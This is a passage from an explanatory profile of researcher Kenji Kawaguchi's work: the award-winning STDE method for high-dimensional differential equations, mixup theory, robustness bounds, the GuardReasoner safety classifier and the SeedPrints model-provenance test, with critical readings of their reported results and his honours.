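The advantage is smaller when sampling leaves out less. On equations with few variables but derivatives of third or fourth order, STDE was roughly twice as fast as the standard approach. With 100 variables, an exact method called Forward Laplacian ran 1,975 steps per second, while STDE with 100 axes ran 1,035.

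The errors need more careful reading. For these tests, the team first chose a solution and then worked out which f it satisfies, so that they could measure the error exactly. The solution was

u = (1 − |x|²) Σ cᵢ sin(xᵢ + cos xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₁ cos xᵢ)

on a ball of radius 1, with random numbers cᵢ. It looks intricate, but a rough calculation suggests that it gets simpler as variables are added. The squares of the coordinates sum to at most 1, so when there are a million of them a typical coordinate is no larger than 0.001, and every sine is close to sin 1. The whole sum then typically varies by only about 0.1% from point to point. Since the network has the factor 1 − |x|² built in, it could reach an error of about 0.1% by learning a single number. The reported errors were 0.14% with 100 axes and 0.40% with 16.

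So the million-variable test is strong evidence about speed and memory but weak evidence that STDE can find a complicated solution in that many dimensions. The evidence for that is better with 1,000 variables, where the sum varies by about 3% and the error was 0.06%, so the network had learned much more than a constant. The team also tried three time-dependent equations with up to 10,000 variables and checked the answers at one point against another numerical method. With 10,000 variables, the errors ranged from 0.04% to 1.7%.

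Sampling noise is the other main limit. On a Poisson equation with a million variables and a different test solution, sampling 16 axes per step left an error of 9%. Sampling 50 almost eliminated the error, but the test with 100,000 variables still used 16, and its error stayed at 9%. Noise also biases the loss slightly, because squaring makes errors in both directions positive. In the earlier example, if the equation requires a Laplacian of 8, f satisfies it exactly, but the estimates 10 and 6 each give a squared error of 4. Multiplying the errors of two independent estimates would remove the bias on average. The experiments used a single estimate because the bias was very small in practice. Shi and colleagues did not try to reduce the noise, and they left the trade-off between less computation per step and more noise for further study.

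### The award and its background

Zekun Shi, Zheyuan Hu, Min Lin and Kawaguchi wrote the paper. Lin headed research at Sea AI Lab, with which Shi was also affiliated. NeurIPS (2024) named it one of two best papers in a main track of 4,037. Marco Cuturi led the award committee. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) wrote that earlier methods could reduce the computation needed for either high-order derivatives or many dimensions, while this one could address both. They also thought it opened up possibilities for scientific uses of neural networks and for training with higher-order derivatives more generally.

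The paper builds on the work with Karniadakis, citing four papers that he, Hu and Kawaguchi wrote together, all from 2023 or early 2024. SDGD is the baseline in the experiments, and STDE includes both SDGD and the random-direction method as special cases. The earlier projects on activation functions and divided regions established the collaboration and brought Hu into it, but they did not supply the technique, and the paper cites neither.

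The university's claims went beyond the experiments. NUS Computing's *NUS Presidential Young Professor Kenji Kawaguchi wins Best Paper Award at NeurIPS* (2025) lists renewable energy, drug discovery and simulating entire galaxies among the potential applications, but the paper reports no tests of them. According to the announcement, traditional methods would have needed weeks to solve the million-dimensional problem, but the paper gives no such figure.

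Later work on PINNs has taken up the method. *Quasi-Random Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) explains STDE in an appendix, presenting it as a way to handle equations whose order and dimension are too high for conventional automatic differentiation.

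## What does his group at NUS work on, and how has it been recognised?

Kawaguchi leads the Deep Learning Lab at NUS, where he wants theory and practice to form what NUS Computing calls a "positive feedback loop". He teaches two courses, one on neural networks and deep learning and the other on the theory and algorithms of machine learning. He is also a faculty affiliate of the NUS Institute of Data Science. Kawaguchi told applicants they could choose their own topics in *PhD program and postdoc position in CS at NUS*, a recruiting page from about the time he took up the post.

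Kodai Kawamura, who came from Tokyo University of Science, describes himself as a first-year doctoral student working under Kawaguchi and another NUS professor, Anji Liu. In January 2025 NUS Computing said that Zekun Shi and Zheyuan Hu, listed first and second on the prizewinning NeurIPS paper, were doctoral students at the school, but it did not name their supervisor.

The group now works on subjects ranging from molecules and proteins to image generation and planning, and Kawaguchi's role has changed. Of the 21 papers from 2024 in NUS Computing's selection of his publications, he is the first author of none and the last author of eight. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher, while the roles of middle authors vary widely.

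### Training on mixtures

A network can be accurate on average and still be unreliable. In a well-known example, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a cheap training technique that gives some protection. It trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of examples:

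new input = λ × input 1 + (1 − λ) × input 2

new label = λ × label 1 + (1 − λ) × label 2

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.7, and a certain pixel has a brightness of 200 in a photo of a cat and 100 in a photo of a dog. The mixed photo has a brightness of 170 there, and its label is 70% cat and 30% dog.

An example with two training inputs, −1 with the label 0 and 1 with the label 1, shows why this might help. A model that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 fits both perfectly, but a tiny change in the input near zero can reverse its answer. If mixup gives the second example a weight of 0.7, it creates the input 0.4 with the label 0.7. This discourages abrupt changes, because the jumping model outputs 1 there instead of 0.7, while a model that rises in a straight line between the two examples fits every mixture.

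Kawaguchi worked on the theory of this while at Harvard. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2020), on which he was one of three equal first authors, shows that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus three terms. These depend on how fast the network's output changes as the input moves, and on how that rate changes. For ReLU networks that choose between two classes, the paper proves that this approximate loss is at least as large as an approximation of the worst loss an attacker could cause by moving each input up to a certain distance. Making the mixup loss small therefore limits the damage from small attacks.

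How small depends on the angle between each input and the direction in which the output changes fastest. The guaranteed distance is proportional to the cosine of this angle, so a guarantee that covers every training example has to use the smallest cosine. In a test on a small network, the smallest cosine rose during training from about 0.00002 to 0.06, while several examples had cosines above 0.8. The overall guarantee is therefore much weaker than the protection some examples get. Attackers who refine their changes over many steps can do more harm than the theorem covers, and the team left open whether combining mixup with other defences could help against them.

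The same terms reduce overfitting. For a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, the team's bound on the generalization gap depends on the number of independent directions in which the data vary, not on the number of features. If 1,000 features are all combinations of the same ten, the main term is a tenth of what a similar argument gives for a standard penalty on large weights. However, *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a finding that on many datasets, mixup-trained models start to perform worse after many passes through the data. One explanation is that mixed labels are partly noise, which the network begins to fit once it has learned the useful features.

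Reliability also requires calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021), with Kawaguchi as the third of four authors, proves that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity. Training that uses unlabelled data can make calibration worse, and the paper also shows that mixup reduces this problem.

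Engineers often correct a network's confidence after training by temperature scaling, which makes all its scores more or less extreme by the same factor. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) cites an observation that mixup's calibration can get worse after this correction. So even if the theorem is right about mixup alone, it may be a poor guide to whether engineers who already use temperature scaling should add mixup.

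Mixup can even make a network less smooth. In *MixupE* (2022), Yingtian Zou, Vikas Verma and seven colleagues, including Bengio and, as last author, Kawaguchi, derived a coefficient for each training example and each output of the network. Mixup tends to reduce the rate at which that output changes with the input when the coefficient is positive, and to increase it when the coefficient is negative. They found negative values early in training when they tested two networks on a standard set of small images. The robustness theorem does not cover this stage, because it assumes that the network already classifies every training example correctly. Their improved method still uses mixup, but also calculates the rates of change directly and penalizes them.

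### A bound that counts occupied boxes

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses "robustness" in another sense. Suppose we divide the space of possible examples into boxes. A learning algorithm is robust if the trained model's loss on a new example is always close to its loss on any training example in the same box. We would expect such a model to generalize, but the bound that researchers had used since 2010 grew with the total number of boxes, known as the covering number. Dividing each of 20 features into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ boxes, so no realistic dataset is large enough to make the bound informative.

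The new bound depends mainly on how many boxes contain training examples, which anyone can count and which is never more than the number of examples. It no longer depends on the whole class of functions that the model could have learned. This fits Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio's 2017 argument that such a class cannot explain why a particular network generalizes.

Neither change requires extra assumptions about where the data come from. In experiments on real data and theoretical models, the improvement over earlier bounds was sometimes nearly exponential. However, the new bound would still be too large to be useful if almost every example fell in its own box.

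### Discrete codes, with Bengio

Apart from MixupE, most of Kawaguchi's later papers with Bengio are about networks that represent information with a limited set of codes instead of arbitrary numbers. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021) applied this to the messages that parts of a network send each other, and a 2022 paper applied it to the goals of a reinforcement learning agent. *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2023) used codes to help a network learn new things without forgetting old ones. *GFlowOut* (2023) instead dealt with choosing which units to switch off at random during training. Kawaguchi was third of seven authors on the 2021 paper, fifth on the next two and twelfth of thirteen on *GFlowOut*.

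### A guard model that reasons first

NUS Computing now lists large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as one of Kawaguchi's two research interests. Companies often run a second, smaller model, called a guard model, to screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Conventional guard models output their verdicts immediately. *GuardReasoner* (2025), on which Kawaguchi is the eighth of ten authors, introduced a guard model that writes out its reasoning first, then outputs verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the chatbot refused.

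The team trained it in two stages:

1. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write reasoning for 127,000 examples, with three or four steps for each, and trained the guard model to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict.
2. They found hard examples, on which repeated attempts gave both right and wrong verdicts, and trained the model to prefer the reasoning that led to the right one.

They made versions with one, three and eight billion parameters and tested them on 13 sets of examples. The scores below are F1 scores in per cent, which are high only if a model catches most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. WildGuard and LLaMA Guard 3 are guard models that anyone can download.

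| Model | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 | 81.75 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 | 78.62 |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8 billion | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

The abstract emphasizes the 20.84-point lead over LLaMA Guard 3, which started from the same base model. More than half of that lead comes from detecting refusals, and WildGuard is only about two points behind. The lead over GPT-4o is 5.47 points by these averages, but 5.74 in the abstract and 5.65 in the version that Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) presented at a workshop. Perhaps more impressively, the smallest GuardReasoner nearly equals WildGuard with about a seventh of the parameters.

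Most of the improvement came from the first stage. In the model with one billion parameters, learning from the written reasoning raised the average by 6.3 points over learning only the verdicts. In the model with eight billion, the second stage added less than one point. Reasoning makes the guard slower. The largest version took 36 milliseconds per query instead of 14 and produced about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 17.

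The team also asked three people to check a sample of the cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label. After correcting the labels that the majority thought wrong, the team reported an average of 90.98. The result suggests that many labels were mistaken, but it overstates the model's accuracy. The team rechecked only cases the model had apparently got wrong, so corrections could only raise its score.

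Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien studied guard models of this type in *Safety Through Reasoning* and concluded that the models learn efficiently from few examples. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a paper Kawaguchi was not involved in, extended the method to models that handle images as well as text.

### Tracing a model to its random start

A language model starts with random weights generated from a number called the seed. In *SeedPrints* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues, including Kawaguchi as the fourth of five authors, found that an untrained model already favours some tokens over others, that these preferences depend on the seed, and that training does not fully erase them. This could help a developer show that somebody has copied a model and trained it further.

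Their test gives two models the same random inputs and finds the outputs that both models score lowest on average. For each of these outputs, it checks whether the inputs that raise the score in one model also tend to raise it in the other. The similarity is very slight (in one demonstration, the correlation between a model and its trained descendants was about 0.006), so the test needs many inputs to tell it from chance.

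SeedPrints matched four trained models to their own starting weights and found no link in four comparisons between different seeds. In a harder test, the team took a model trained on web text and trained it further on computer code. SeedPrints still recognized the model, but none of the four existing methods they tried did. On 696 pairs of models from a standard benchmark, where the changes were more ordinary, SeedPrints was nearly perfect but no better than the strongest existing method. In the version published at ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that testing only after fine-tuning, when detection is easier, may create a false sense of safety. The method needs the model's internal scores, so it would not work on a rival's chatbot that returns only text.

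### Learning to use a search engine

In 2026 Kawaguchi returned to reinforcement learning, the subject of his first paper, as the fifth of seven authors on a paper presenting a method for teaching language models to use tools. A model that has never used a search engine rarely succeeds by trial and error, so it gets few rewards to learn from. Developers therefore usually train it first on many worked solutions, which are expensive to produce.

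In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a few worked examples in the prompt instead. They took three questions from the web and had GPT-5.2 write the solutions. The model they were training imitated these solutions while it practised on other questions, and earned rewards for correct answers in the right format. The team then removed the examples one by one until the model could search without them.

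On five sets of difficult questions, a model with three billion parameters gave exactly the right answer 40.2% of the time on average, compared with 31.1% for the best alternative. With seven billion parameters, the figures were 49.1% and 41.8%, although the alternative was slightly ahead on one of the five sets. Both were small models from 2024, and the results do not show how much a far stronger model would gain.

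### Honours

Almost all the recognition has been for individual papers. The large machine learning conferences present most accepted papers as posters and select a few for talks, so an oral, a spotlight or a long presentation means the organisers ranked a paper near the top. The percentages below are the acceptance rates that NUS Computing gives.

| Conference | Paper | Recognition | Kawaguchi's place |
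|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* | Oral presentation (2%) | Sole author |
| ICLR 2021 | *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* | Spotlight (5%) | Sole author |
| ICLR 2021 | *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* | Spotlight (5%) | Third of five, equal first |
| ICML 2022 | *Robustness Implies Generalization* | Long presentation (2%) | First of four |
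| UAI 2023 | *MixupE* | Best Student Paper Award | Last of nine |
| NeurIPS 2024 | *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* | Best Paper Award | Last of four |

Only the last two are prizes. The student award at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, is for work led by students, so the credit belongs first to Zou and Verma. There appears to be no further award from 2025 or 2026.

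Kawaguchi's main individual distinction is the Presidential Young Professorship, which is a job rather than a prize. He also lists work as a reviewer, area chair or programme committee member for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and COLT, the main conference on learning theory, and as a reviewer for journals including the *Annals of Statistics*. In 2022 he gave an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop on interpolation regularizers, the family of methods that includes mixup.

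Kawaguchi does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI risk or governance, whether in interviews, open letters or statements of his own.
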